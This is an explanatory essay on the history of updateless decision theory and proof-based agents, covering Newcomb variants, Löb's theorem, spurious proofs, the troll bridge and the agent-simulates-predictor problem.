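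If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, the agent may also receive "empty". Its action then has no effect on the prediction, so it takes the $1,000. Its policy earns $990,010 on average when the error rate is 1%. The essay *Coherent care* instead says that updateless decision theory recommends leaving the small box even when the large one is empty, because agents who would do so find the large box full. That is correct if the predictor bases its decision on what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, as Meacham's stingy predictor does. The two recommendations come from applying the same algorithm to different world programs.

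Drescher, in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), describes a harder version. The box holds the million if exactly one of two statements is true. The first is that the agent would one-box on seeing the million, and the second is that a certain very distant digit of pi is zero. The agent can't calculate the digit, so it gives the second statement a probability of 0.1. If it takes the $1,000 whenever the box is empty, its options on seeing the million are worth:

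- One-box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100
- Two-box: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

An agent that treats the full box as a fixed fact may wrongly infer that the digit would be zero if it took both boxes, because it knows that exactly one statement is true. If it had a large bet on zero, it would then take both boxes to win the bet. Drescher raised this as an objection to timeless decision theory. In Dai's calculation, the digit is zero with probability 0.1 whichever output the agent considers. A bet that pays $1 billion on zero therefore adds $100 million to both scores, and the agent still one-boxes.

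### Two copies with different labels

In February 2010, Dai found a problem that the algorithm fails. A predictor copies an agent and tells one copy that its number is 1 and the other that its number is 2. Each copy then chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

Suppose copy 1 considers returning A and has to estimate what this implies about the output for input 2. If it implies that copy 2 also returns A, then by symmetry returning B implies that copy 2 returns B, and both options are worth nothing. If each choice instead implies that copy 2 returns the other letter, both options are worth $10. Either way the options tie, so the agent falls back on some fixed rule, such as choosing the letter that comes first in the alphabet. Copy 2 follows the same reasoning and also returns A. They would do better to toss coins, which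 would earn each of them $5 on average.

The algorithm has no such trouble when the copies receive the same input, because one output determines what they all do. The absent-minded driver, for example, sees the same thing at both exits. In the version of his problem where the causal rule can leave him stuck at the first exit, Dai's algorithm compares always leaving (worth 1) with always continuing (worth 2) and chooses to continue. The numbered copies need different outputs for different inputs, but the first version of the algorithm considers only one input at a time.

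Dai's fix, version 1.1, initially ignores the input and scores policies, which are tables that assign an output to every input.

| Output for 1 | Output for 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie, but this tie does no harm. Both copies run the same program, so they break it in the same way. If they settle on "A for 1, B for 2", each looks up its own number, and they return different letters. In McAllister's notation, the agent finds the policy f with the highest value of

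EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

and then returns f(X). Since X appears nowhere in the sum, the agent can do the whole calculation once, before it observes anything. The price is the number of policies. With two outputs and 20 possible inputs there are 2²⁰ of them, or 1,048,576, whereas the first version compares two outputs each time it runs.

One defence of the first version is that it would have been enough with the right mathematical intuition. If copy 1 is sure that copy 2 will return B whatever happens, copy 1 returns A, and if copy 2 is sure that copy 1 will return A, copy 2 returns B. This works only because whoever wrote the intuition had already chosen the policy.

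Version 1.1 also relies on the copies having the same code and preferences. Two agents with different programs might break the tie differently. If agent 1 settles on "A for 1, B for 2" and agent 2 on "B for 1, A for 2", both return A. Dai concluded from this that if logical links between decisions can't always coordinate an agent with its own copies, they are unlikely to produce a fair agreement among agents that want different things.

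### What the theory assumed

The theory relies heavily on the mathematical intuition, but Dai doesn't say how to build one. It has to give sensible probabilities for what would happen if S returned Y on input X, even though S returns only one output on X and supposing any other is a counterpossible, a supposition that is logically impossible. Dai calls logical uncertainty an open problem and describes the use of expected utility for it as a temporary placeholder. Later researchers replaced the intuition with a search for proofs.

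The theory also needs a list of programs and their weights. Dai suggests defaulting to the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure exists physically, which would require the agent to have preferences about all of mathematics. Even for a single universe, the designer must translate preferences about people and objects into preferences about how a program runs, which Dai lists as a second open problem. The weights matter because the agent never revises them, and in counterfactual mugging they determine whether the agent pays.

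Finally, the agent has to recognise itself inside the world programs. A literal call to S is easy to find, but no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs always give the same outputs. The way someone writes the world program can also determine the answer in advance. Suppose that in the program for the open boxes, the predictor examines S₁, a separately named copy of S. This program pays the same as the original for the output that S actually returns. But if the agent imagines changing the output of S while S₁ stays the same, the prediction stays fixed and two-boxing looks better. Dai's idea of logical consequences is meant to prevent this, because S₁ is equivalent to S, but it depends on the mathematical intuition detecting the equivalence.

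Choosing a whole policy doesn't remove this difficulty. In the comments on the 2009 post, Dai considered an AI that, given input X, returns the output its creator would have entered for X in a giant table if the creator had chosen each output by their own decision theory when coding the AI. If the creator follows causal decision theory, the AI will pay a mugger who makes the prediction after the AI is written, but not one who made it earlier, because nothing in the table could have caused that earlier prediction.

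In the same discussion, Dai and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far logical dependence extends. Dai imagined two people who each design an AI to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the source code hidden. He thought both designers should make their AIs defect, because their decisions are independent. He argued that if everyone else built cooperators, a single designer with a brain lesion that made him choose defection would win. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who confidently expects skilled designers to defect is already predicting the output of their reasoning, so the designers' decisions are linked. Dai accepted that some link could exist, but expected it to be weak among people with different intuitions. The theory gives no way to measure how strong the link is.

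### Barnett's causal alternative

Barnett tries to reach similar verdicts without logical suppositions. Barnett's argument against such suppositions targets functional decision theory, a later relative of Dai's theory, but it applies to logical consequences in general. Suppose act a leads to a better outcome than act b, so the agent's decision function returns a. To evaluate b, the agent supposes that the function returns b, which contradicts the fact that it returns a. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that b leads to a better outcome than a.

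Barnett's policy-based causal decision theory therefore uses only physical causes. Its causal graph contains a node for the agent's policy, with one arrow to the act and another to anything that predicts or copies the agent. An ordinary causal theorist can accept the same graph, but intervenes on the act. Barnett intervenes on the policy:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | do(policy = "take a in this problem")) × U(outcome)

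In Newcomb's problem, setting the policy to one-boxing changes both the prediction and the act, so the agent one-boxes. In the smoking example, the policy does not affect whether the agent has the gene, so the agent smokes. Barnett admits that the second conclusion is less certain than it seems, because a gene that shapes how a person decides could count as part of the policy, and it is hard to draw the line.

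The policy node has to be a physical thing that exists at a particular time. Barnett proposes using the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, such as its original source code, even if someone wrote it on a napkin. Two examples show how this affects agents' decisions. In the first, a professor writes an exact algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent that runs it. The writing causes both agents' behaviour, so each agent cooperates with the other in the twins' game. In the second, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to choose the same algorithm independently. Neither design causes the other, so each agent defects and gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

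Dai's theory recommends cooperation in both stories, provided the agents know that they run equivalent programs. Anyone who cooperates on the grounds that the two agents are sure to reason alike will find Barnett's verdict on the second story hard to accept, because the agents are equally sure to reason alike in both stories. A defender of the verdict can answer that the students might have chosen different algorithms, but by assumption they didn't, and the agents know this.

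Barnett's theory also needs a separate rule about observations. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's policy exists before the toss, so the agent could either treat the coin as fixed on tails and refuse, or treat it as still random and pay. Barnett chooses the second option, ruling that the agent should ignore anything it observes between forming its policy and acting. Barnett concedes that there is no compelling argument for this rule in the mugging case itself, but defends it by pointing to Parfit's hitchhiker, who needs the same rule to be rescued.

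The theory seems to have the same fault as Dai's first version. Barnett treats two policies as different only if they disagree about the agent's current act, which lets the gym customer stay unsure about having registered. But if being copy 1 and being copy 2 count as different decision problems, a policy for one copy doesn't determine what the other does, and the copies again have no way to coordinate.

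## Agents that find dependence by proof, 2010 to 2019

Dai left open how to build the "mathematical intuition" that updateless decision theory relies on. *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, posted in August 2010 by Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it on LessWrong), replaced the intuition with a search for proofs. The post generalizes a proof-searching algorithm Slepnev had already found that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. The general version was precise enough for others to prove when such an agent chooses well and when it fails.

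### The proof-searching agent

In Slepnev's model, the world is a program U() that returns a utility, and the agent is a program A() that returns a number that represents an act. Neither program takes input or uses randomness, and the agent can read the code of both. The agent works in three steps.

1. It searches for proofs, up to a fixed maximum length, of statements of the form "if A() = a then U() = u".
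2. Among the statements it has proved, it finds the one with the highest u.
3. It returns the a in that statement.

The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe what programs do. Newcomb's problem looks like this, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing:

```
U():
    box1 = 1,000
    box2 = 1,000,000 if A() is 1, otherwise 0
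    if A() is 1: return box2
    if A() is 2: return box1 + box2
```

The predictor runs the agent's code to fill the second box, and the last two lines run it again for the actual choice. Both runs return the same number, so the agent can easily prove, without looking at its own code, "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000".

The agent one-boxes unless it finds a better result for two-boxing. Suppose it also proved "if A() = 2 then U() = 5,000,000". U() can't have two values, so the agent could prove that A() is not 2. Since a false supposition implies anything, it could then prove that two-boxing yields any amount. Given enough time to search, it would two-box to get a larger amount, and arithmetic would have proved something false, namely that A() is not 2. So if arithmetic proves only truths, the agent finds just one value for each act, and it one-boxes.

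The agent can't use this argument to predict its own choice, because the argument assumes that arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the agent never notices that one of the options it is comparing is impossible.

This partly answers Barnett's objection that anything follows from supposing an act the agent doesn't take. If the agent one-boxes, "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 5,000,000" are both true only because A() = 2 is false. But the agent can prove only the first, which fits how the boxes work.

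A commenter on Slepnev's post gave an example in which an agent chooses badly because it believes true statements. In it, U() returns 1,000 for act 1 and 5 for act 2. The agent uses probability estimates instead of proofs, and is 99% confident that if it performs act 1 it gets 1, and that if it performs act 2 it gets 5. So it chooses act 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first because the agent never performs act 1. Scoring the estimates by how much probability they gave to false statements would therefore reveal no error.

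### Links that the agent has to discover

Nesov, who had posed counterfactual mugging, developed the idea in *Controlling Constant Programs* (September 2010). Suppose the predictor runs A2(), which is equivalent to A() but has different code. A proof-searching agent that can prove A() = A2() will still one-box, because it can derive the value of U() from each assumption about its own output.

Nesov also describes a version in which the world program receives the agent's act as an explicit parameter, while the predictor still uses A2(). The agent may then count only the effect that passes through the parameter. Nesov advises substituting the agent's code for the parameter, ignoring where the substitution was made, and working out every dependence from scratch. He calls this kind of influence "ambient control", because the agent influences the world wherever something depends on its decision.

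The search can miss some of these links. One commenter on Slepnev's post noted that an agent with limited resources may be able to prove a fact about one program but not about another that computes the same thing.

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) applies a similar algorithm to two identical agents who must each cooperate or defect. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The algorithm goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first act that provably leads to the current outcome. It finds no proof that either act yields 3, because the agents always act alike. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

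### The five-and-ten problem

Small changes to the search can make an agent fail at a much easier choice. In *Embedded Agency*, an agent that wants only money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. U() returns 5 if A() = 5 and 10 if A() = 10. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

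An agent with this design always takes the $5 if it searches for proofs for long enough, even though its rule is to take the $10 unless it proves that the $5 is better. According to Slepnev, Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice that proof-searching agents have this problem.

The failure comes from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be any statement. If arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then arithmetic can prove P itself. With □ standing for "it is provable that" and → for "implies", this is

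□(□P → P) → □P

Löb's theorem shows that arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. This may be surprising, since arithmetic's proofs are supposed to be reliable.

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof that favours the $5, so A() = 5.
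3. From the code of U(), it follows that U() = 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A() = 10 is false, so the second half of P is true as well, because an "if" statement with a false "if" part is true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the code of the two programs, so arithmetic can carry them out. This gives □(□P → P).
7. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
8. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

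Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It is valid, but its conclusion, "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. More thought doesn't help, and neither does experience, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it is worth.

People seem to avoid this problem. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might think "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", but this odd prediction is harmless because they still take the $10. The formal agent can make an equally odd prediction about taking the $10 and therefore take the $5.

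### How long the search is and what comes first

Step 2 assumes that if a proof exists, the agent finds it. Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching eventually. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version for searches of limited length and used it to show that programs that read each other's code, like Arbital's proof-searching pair, can still cooperate under such limits.

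Critch's theorem assumes that arithmetic can verify a proof using a second proof whose length grows only in proportion to the first. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives the theorem from a weaker condition, under which the length of the second proof may grow as a polynomial in the length of the first. Two copies of a cooperating program then succeed whenever their search limit is above some threshold. The threshold is unknown, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists finding an explicit value for a specific formal system as an open problem. Solving it would also help show how long an agent must search before it is misled by a spurious proof.

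Making the agent look for short proofs first does not always prevent spurious proofs. It works in the simple five-and-ten problem, because the genuine proof that taking the $10 yields $10 is very short. But in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev describes a world program that does a long, complicated calculation before it returns 10. Any genuine proof has to work through this calculation. The spurious proof can skip it by establishing that the agent will choose the other act, so the agent may find it first. If the calculation ended in 0 instead, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right choice by luck.

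In Slepnev's main example, which doesn't depend on proof length, an agent receives a proof from a separate program, checks that it is valid, and performs the act the proof shows to be best. The separate program looks for a proof that the worse act is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. Checking the proof is therefore not enough to protect the agent from choosing the worse act.

### Doing what one proves one will not do

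Nesov found a repair in April 2011, and Slepnev showed that it works in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that December. The agent gets an extra first step:

1. If arithmetic proves that A() ≠ a for some act a, do a at once.
2. Otherwise, for each act a, find a value u for which arithmetic proves "if A() = a then U() = u". If some act has no such value, give up.
3. Do the act with the highest value.

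Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The agent also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. It uses this to check whether a proof exists, however long.

In the five-and-ten problem, arithmetic can prove from the code of U() that taking the $10 yields $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 yields nothing, the two results together would prove that the agent won't take the $10. Step 1 would then make the agent take it, so arithmetic would have proved something false. So if arithmetic proves only truths, it can't prove that taking the $10 yields nothing. The same argument shows that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

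More generally, if arithmetic proves what value each act has, the agent does the act with the highest value. Unlike Slepnev's earlier agent, it doesn't need an arbitrary maximum proof length.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that an agent can get the same protection by searching in the right order. For each act, the agent goes through a list of possible utilities and records the first one it can prove. If it is provable in arithmetic that the agent won't do an act, every value on the list for that act is provable, so the agent records the first.

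Suppose the list for the $10 starts with 0 and the list for the $5 starts with 5. If the agent provably refuses the $10, it records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, so it refuses the $10. By Löb's theorem, the refusal is provable, and the agent takes the $5. Suppose instead that both lists start with 10, the highest possible utility, and that the agent takes the $10 if there is a tie. If the agent provably refused the $10, it would record 10 for the $10 and take it, so no proof of refusal can exist. Benson-Tilsen proves that only an order that starts with the highest possible utility guarantees the best act whatever the payoffs are. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm searches in this order.

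These repairs have several costs. Nobody can build a halting oracle, although later versions of the agent use provability logic, a simpler logic of statements about what is provable, and can run on an ordinary computer. The agent also needs a provable value for each act. It may not have one if the outcome depends on chance, or if other agents are searching for proofs about it. Slepnev said in the comments that he had a good account of problems with easy proofs and none for games with unequal payoffs. (He was also still stuck on predictors weaker than the agent.)

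Benson-Tilsen is uneasy that the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself, and isn't sure that the agent would keep the first step if it could rewrite its own code. The method also can't judge other agents. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always chooses Low, worth 1, when it could have chosen Medium, worth 2, or High, worth 3. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't choose Medium, so it also proves "if the program chooses Medium, the result is 3". If their algorithm considers Medium before High, it wrongly picks Medium as the program's best option. An agent could falsify a proof that it won't do something by doing it, but it can't falsify a proof about another program this way.

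### Uncertainty and experiment as alternatives

*Embedded Agency* shows that an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a similar problem. The agent can't calculate the expected utility of an act that it is certain not to do, as in Newcomb's problem with open boxes and a perfect predictor.

A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the result can still be misleading. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The right path then looks bad because the agent expects to get into trouble if it is damaged. It may go left for this reason alone, without having learned anything about the paths themselves.

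The agent could instead try each act occasionally, at random times it can't predict. This teaches it what the paths are like, but an unpredictable act may have different results from the same act done as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that applies for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer can read its code. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it, but an agent with a policy of stealing won't get the job.

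### The troll bridge

The rule of doing what one proves one won't do creates its own problem, which the mathematician Sam Eisenstat discovered. Demski presents it as a story in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which is worth −10. In the simplest version, the troll does this only if arithmetic is inconsistent, so crossing is safe if arithmetic is consistent.

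The agent looks for proofs about both acts, does the one with the higher proved utility, and stays off the bridge if they tie. Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose Q is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. According to its code, the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields some better value, such as 10.
3. Arithmetic has then proved two different values for crossing. It can also check the agent's search and prove that the agent crosses, so it is inconsistent.
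4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if Q is provable, Q is true. Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so Q is provable by Löb's theorem.

The agent therefore proves that crossing would destroy the bridge and wades through the stream. One reader objected that the proof depends on what the agent does in a tie. Demski replied that the troll can change its rule to match an agent with a different default.

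Avoiding the bridge is understandable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. Demski is troubled by the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, and he shows that an agent that weighs risks can be wrongly certain of this too. This second agent chooses by expected utility, except that it immediately does any act to which it gives probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. If crossing provably yields −10, the agent won't choose it by expected utility. It could then cross only because it gave crossing probability 0, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent is again certain of an explosion. Even if an explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001, it would give up a gain of 10 to avoid the bridge.

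Repeated safe crossings don't solve the agent's problem either. Demski considers a learner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, revises them as it finds proofs, and sometimes crosses at random. The troll punishes the random crossings. The learner may cross safely for a long time when it isn't acting at random, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof and never cross again. An agent that learns only from rewards, without using logic, can keep crossing if it starts out confident enough.

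Some readers thought the agent's reasoning was sane. They argued that the agent would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so it should not cross. Demski answered with the example of a chess player, who has to work out where a move leads before judging it insane. A player who instead assumed that only a madman would make the move, and that a madman would play the rest of the game badly, could reject a good move just because they weren't going to make it.

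I think both sides are partly right. An observer who understands the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, because the step is evidence that something has gone wrong. But the agent is trying to work out what would happen if it crossed, and this evidence is misleading for that purpose. Demski compares the case to that of a smoker whose gene causes both smoking and cancer. Proof-searching agents treat an act they are only supposing as if they had observed it, as the evidential rule does, so they give up a harmless act because it would be bad news.

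Eisenstat gives a similar diagnosis in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where the safe act is worth 5 and the risky one is worth 10 or 0. The argument moves backwards from the act to the proof search that must have caused it, and then to the inconsistency of arithmetic. Pearl's "do" operation blocks such inferences in a causal graph, but Eisenstat thinks nobody has a good equivalent for logic. An equivalent would have to block the inference from the act to an inconsistency in arithmetic but keep the link between the agent's decision and a predictor that runs the same code. Without that link, the agent would go back to two-boxing.

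Demski calls the situation a catch-22 because the rule that protects agents from spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, also stops them from crossing the bridge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he argues that the evidential rule is right about what would follow from an act, because an agent whose expectations differ from it will accept bets that are sure to lose money. He still calls the troll bridge problem "real and concerning".

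More recent work has moved away from agents that need proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility, partly because Löb's theorem also makes it hard for proof-based agents to trust their successors. But an agent that uses probabilities still won't cross the bridge if it becomes certain of whatever it can prove.

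## When the agent can simulate its predictor, from 2011

In most of the problems so far, the predictor could work out the agent's choice, but the agent could not work out the prediction. In "agent simulates predictor", the agent can also work out the prediction, because it has enough computing power to run the predictor's program to the end. It therefore learns what is in the closed box before it chooses, and it ends up with less money than it would have without the extra computing power.

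Gary Drescher devised the problem, and Slepnev published it with his own formal model in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). Slepnev had already included it in a list of open problems in 2010, and a LessWrong contributor who returned to the list 13 years later judged it still open.

### How the stronger reasoner loses

The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem with closed boxes. The predictor is too slow to simulate the agent, so it relies on general knowledge of the agent's decision theory and computing power. A slow reasoner can often predict a fast one this way. Someone who can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head still knows that a calculator will show an even product if one of the numbers is even.

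Suppose the agent follows updateless decision theory. It runs the predictor's program and finds that the closed box contains X dollars, where X is either 0 or 1,000,000. It concludes that one-boxing pays X and two-boxing pays X + 1,000, so it takes both boxes.

The predictor can follow this argument without running the agent, because the argument is the same for both values of X. The agent has time to find X and will then prefer two-boxing, whatever X is. So the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000. A much simpler program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, because the predictor can easily predict its choice.

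The events in the problem are consistent, since the predictor correctly predicts the agent's decision and the agent is right about what was predicted. One reader thought the problem contradicted itself, because the predictor responds to the agent's decision while the agent treats the prediction as the same whatever it decides. The open question is whether the agent should hold the prediction fixed when it compares its options.

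### The step that removes the dependence

Before it runs the predictor, the agent may think that the box is more likely to be full if it one-boxes. Afterwards, it gives "the box is full" a probability of either 0 or 1, and conditioning on its own act can't change such a probability:

P(full | one-box) = P(full | two-box) = P(full)

The dependence disappears from the agent's reasoning at this step. The agent has calculated the boxes' contents correctly, but it then assumes the same contents when it considers a hypothetical act. The predictor reached its conclusion by reasoning about the agent's program, and it would have reached a different one if that program had one-boxed whatever the simulation showed.

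In version 1.1 of Dai's theory, the agent chooses a whole policy, but this doesn't restore the dependence. The agent learns the prediction from its own calculations, not from an input, so it has only two policies to compare, "one-box" and "two-box". The theory leaves observations out of the scoring but keeps the results of calculations, so the agent scores both policies with the same mathematical intuition, which is already certain of X. The scores are again X and X + 1,000.

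Another reader asked why the agent wouldn't one-box anyway, for the same reason that it pays the counterfactual mugger. In the mugging program, the agent can see from the code that the predictor computes the agent's output for "heads". Here, it would need a proof that one-boxing leads the predictor to expect one-boxing. The proof-searching agent doesn't find one, because it would have to know that it will decide after using only a small part of its computing power, and in fact it uses all of it. Slepnev said the problem was that the existing versions of the theory "have no concept of 'stop thinking'".

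### Computing power and stronger axioms

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a 2014 post by the LessWrong writer orthonormal, compares two versions of the problem in which both parties search for proofs. One party uses Peano arithmetic and can use proofs of any length. The other has a limit on proof length but uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that all theorems of Peano arithmetic are true.

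In both versions, the predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do and fills the box only if it proves that the agent will one-box. Like Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm, the agent goes through the possible payoffs from the best, $1,001,000, to the worst, and performs the first act that it proves will yield the payoff it is considering.

Suppose first that the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses arithmetic. The agent's search is finite, so arithmetic can prove how it ends by following the program step by step. That proof may be too long for the agent to find, but the agent can prove that it exists. The agent can also prove that arithmetic proves only true statements, so it has a short proof that the predictor will prove one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxes. One-boxing therefore pays $1,000,000.

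If ZFC is consistent, the agent can't also prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If it did, it would take both boxes, the predictor would prove this, and the box would be empty, contrary to what the agent had proved. The agent therefore one-boxes and gets the million.

Now swap the two systems. The agent has unlimited proofs in arithmetic, so it can follow the predictor's whole search.

- If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and takes both boxes.
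- If the box is empty, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,000. It finds no proof of anything better, so it again takes both boxes.

ZFC has a short proof that covers both cases. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty. This version is very similar to Slepnev's 2011 model, in which the agent also has more computing power and the predictor has stronger axioms.

A commenter on the post partly defended the losing agent. Arithmetic can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable, and perhaps it is right to two-box. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing pays $0 and doesn't prove that it pays $1,000,000. If the $0 proof were merely a spurious proof about an act that the agent won't take, one might expect the agent to prove both payoffs or neither.

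The successful agent knows how the prediction depends on its action without knowing what the prediction is. But the post doesn't explain how an agent can reach this state of knowledge. An agent that can already calculate the prediction needs some other way to keep the result from determining its choice.

### Deciding before the prediction matters

Simulating the predictor is harmless in itself. The table shows how several programs do against a predictor that uses sound axioms, searches only for short proofs, and leaves the box empty if it finds none.

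| Program | What the predictor proves | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes at once | It will one-box | $1,000,000 |
| Simulates the predictor, then one-boxes whatever it finds | It will one-box | $1,000,000 |
| Simulates the predictor, then takes both boxes because that pays $1,000 more | It will two-box | $1,000 |
| Simulates the predictor, then two-boxes if the box is full and one-boxes if it is empty | Nothing | $0 |
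| One-boxes after a calculation that the predictor can't follow | Nothing | $0 |

The second program has as much information as the third and receives $999,000 more. A general theory would have to behave like the second program here while still using its calculations in other problems.

Nesov suggested that the agent could decide quickly, using a small fraction of its resources, so that the predictor can try to work out what it will do. Slepnev thought this might lead to a good solution but didn't know how to make it precise. A reader proposed letting proofs refer to their own length. The agent could then prove that relying on any proof longer than some limit N pays at most $1,000, and choose an act supported by a shorter proof. But the proof-searching agents of the time could not act on such a conclusion, so they would find the long proof and use it anyway.

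It is also hard to say when the agent should stop searching for proofs. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if it proves, within a limited time, that the agent one-boxes. An agent with a much shorter search could prove that one-boxing pays the million, because the predictor can easily follow such a short search. But an agent that always stops that early will do badly in problems that need more thought. It would be better for the agent to recognize partway through the search that it should stop in this problem. It would have to do so early enough that the predictor could still prove what it does, but late enough to have checked that the predictor makes no false predictions, since otherwise it can't rule out getting money from both boxes. The length-limited version of Löb's theorem makes it unlikely that any point in the search meets both conditions. An agent that assigns probabilities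 to mathematical statements may have such a point, so in some later theories the agent chooses a policy based on its early logical beliefs.

In one variant, the agent can't avoid simulating the predictor, because it gets no money unless it submits a correct simulation along with its choice. It could answer in two parts, committing to one-boxing first and running the simulation afterwards. But if it acts only on proofs, it would have to prove in advance that it will later produce a correct simulation, and such agents have trouble proving that their own later reasoning is reliable.

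Another proposal has the agent look for a formula for the payoff in terms of its own output, then choose the output with the highest value. The right formula gives $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Slepnev had considered a similar design and found that it could fail even in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The agent might first find the formula "the payoff is $1,000 whatever I do". Both acts then tie, and if the agent breaks the tie by two-boxing, it gets $1,000, which makes the formula true.

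Benson-Tilsen's agent knows the order in which it searches for proofs, but this doesn't make it decide early. It has a halting oracle, so the order affects only which provable value it records for each act, not how much it can find out before choosing. Benson-Tilsen also considers this self-knowledge dangerous because it allows spurious proofs to mislead the agent. The model excludes the present problem by assuming that any two agents that perform the same act get the same payoff. That assumption fails in the table, where four of the five programs one-box and two of those four get nothing.

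### Whether the problem is fair

Leong raised this difference in payoffs in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* (2018). Yudkowsky and Soares had pointed out that no algorithm can do well in every problem, because a problem could always be designed to punish every agent except those that choose alphabetically. They regard Newcomb's problem as fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides, not how it decides. Leong argued that agent simulates predictor fails this test, because the predictor may be wrong about an algorithm that is too complex for it to predict. He thought an unfair problem can still matter, since life is often unfair too.

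A contributor to the discussion had defined three classes of fair problems, using single-player games, programs with a halting oracle and formulas of provability logic. Agent simulates predictor didn't fit any of them, and the contributor had found no suitable class for programs without an oracle.

A critic in an earlier LessWrong thread compared the predictor to a rock, arguing that if the prediction doesn't vary with the agent's decision, the agent has no more reason to one-box than if a rock had determined the boxes' contents. The critic also objected to comparing the agent with a simple one-boxer, because the one-boxer faces a different rock and therefore a different problem.

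Defenders of the problem reply that this predictor, unlike a rock, reasons about the agent. It leaves the box empty because it has worked out that the agent will simulate it and then two-box. The critic's claim that the prediction doesn't depend on the decision also relies on the updateless theory's account of dependence, which is the account in dispute. Although the two programs face different box contents, as the critic says, a designer who had to choose one of them to send into the problem would choose the simple one-boxer. Dai's theory began as an attempt to say what program a designer should write.

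Another argument for taking the problem seriously is that it resembles bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2015) quotes a game from Soares and Fallenstein in which a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent follows updateless decision theory and can simulate the human. If the human writes 9, the agent discovers this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. Two equally powerful agents could presumably settle on 5 each, but here the weaker player gets $9. (Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev, but a commenter on Leong's post claimed to have invented it and believed that Drescher had distilled his problem from it.)

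If the agent were known to write 5 whatever its simulation showed, a human who understood this would also write 5. But the agent would get nothing against someone who wrote 9 anyway. Ignoring a simulation helps the agent only if the other party can foresee that the agent will ignore it and responds accordingly, as the predictor does in agent simulates predictor.

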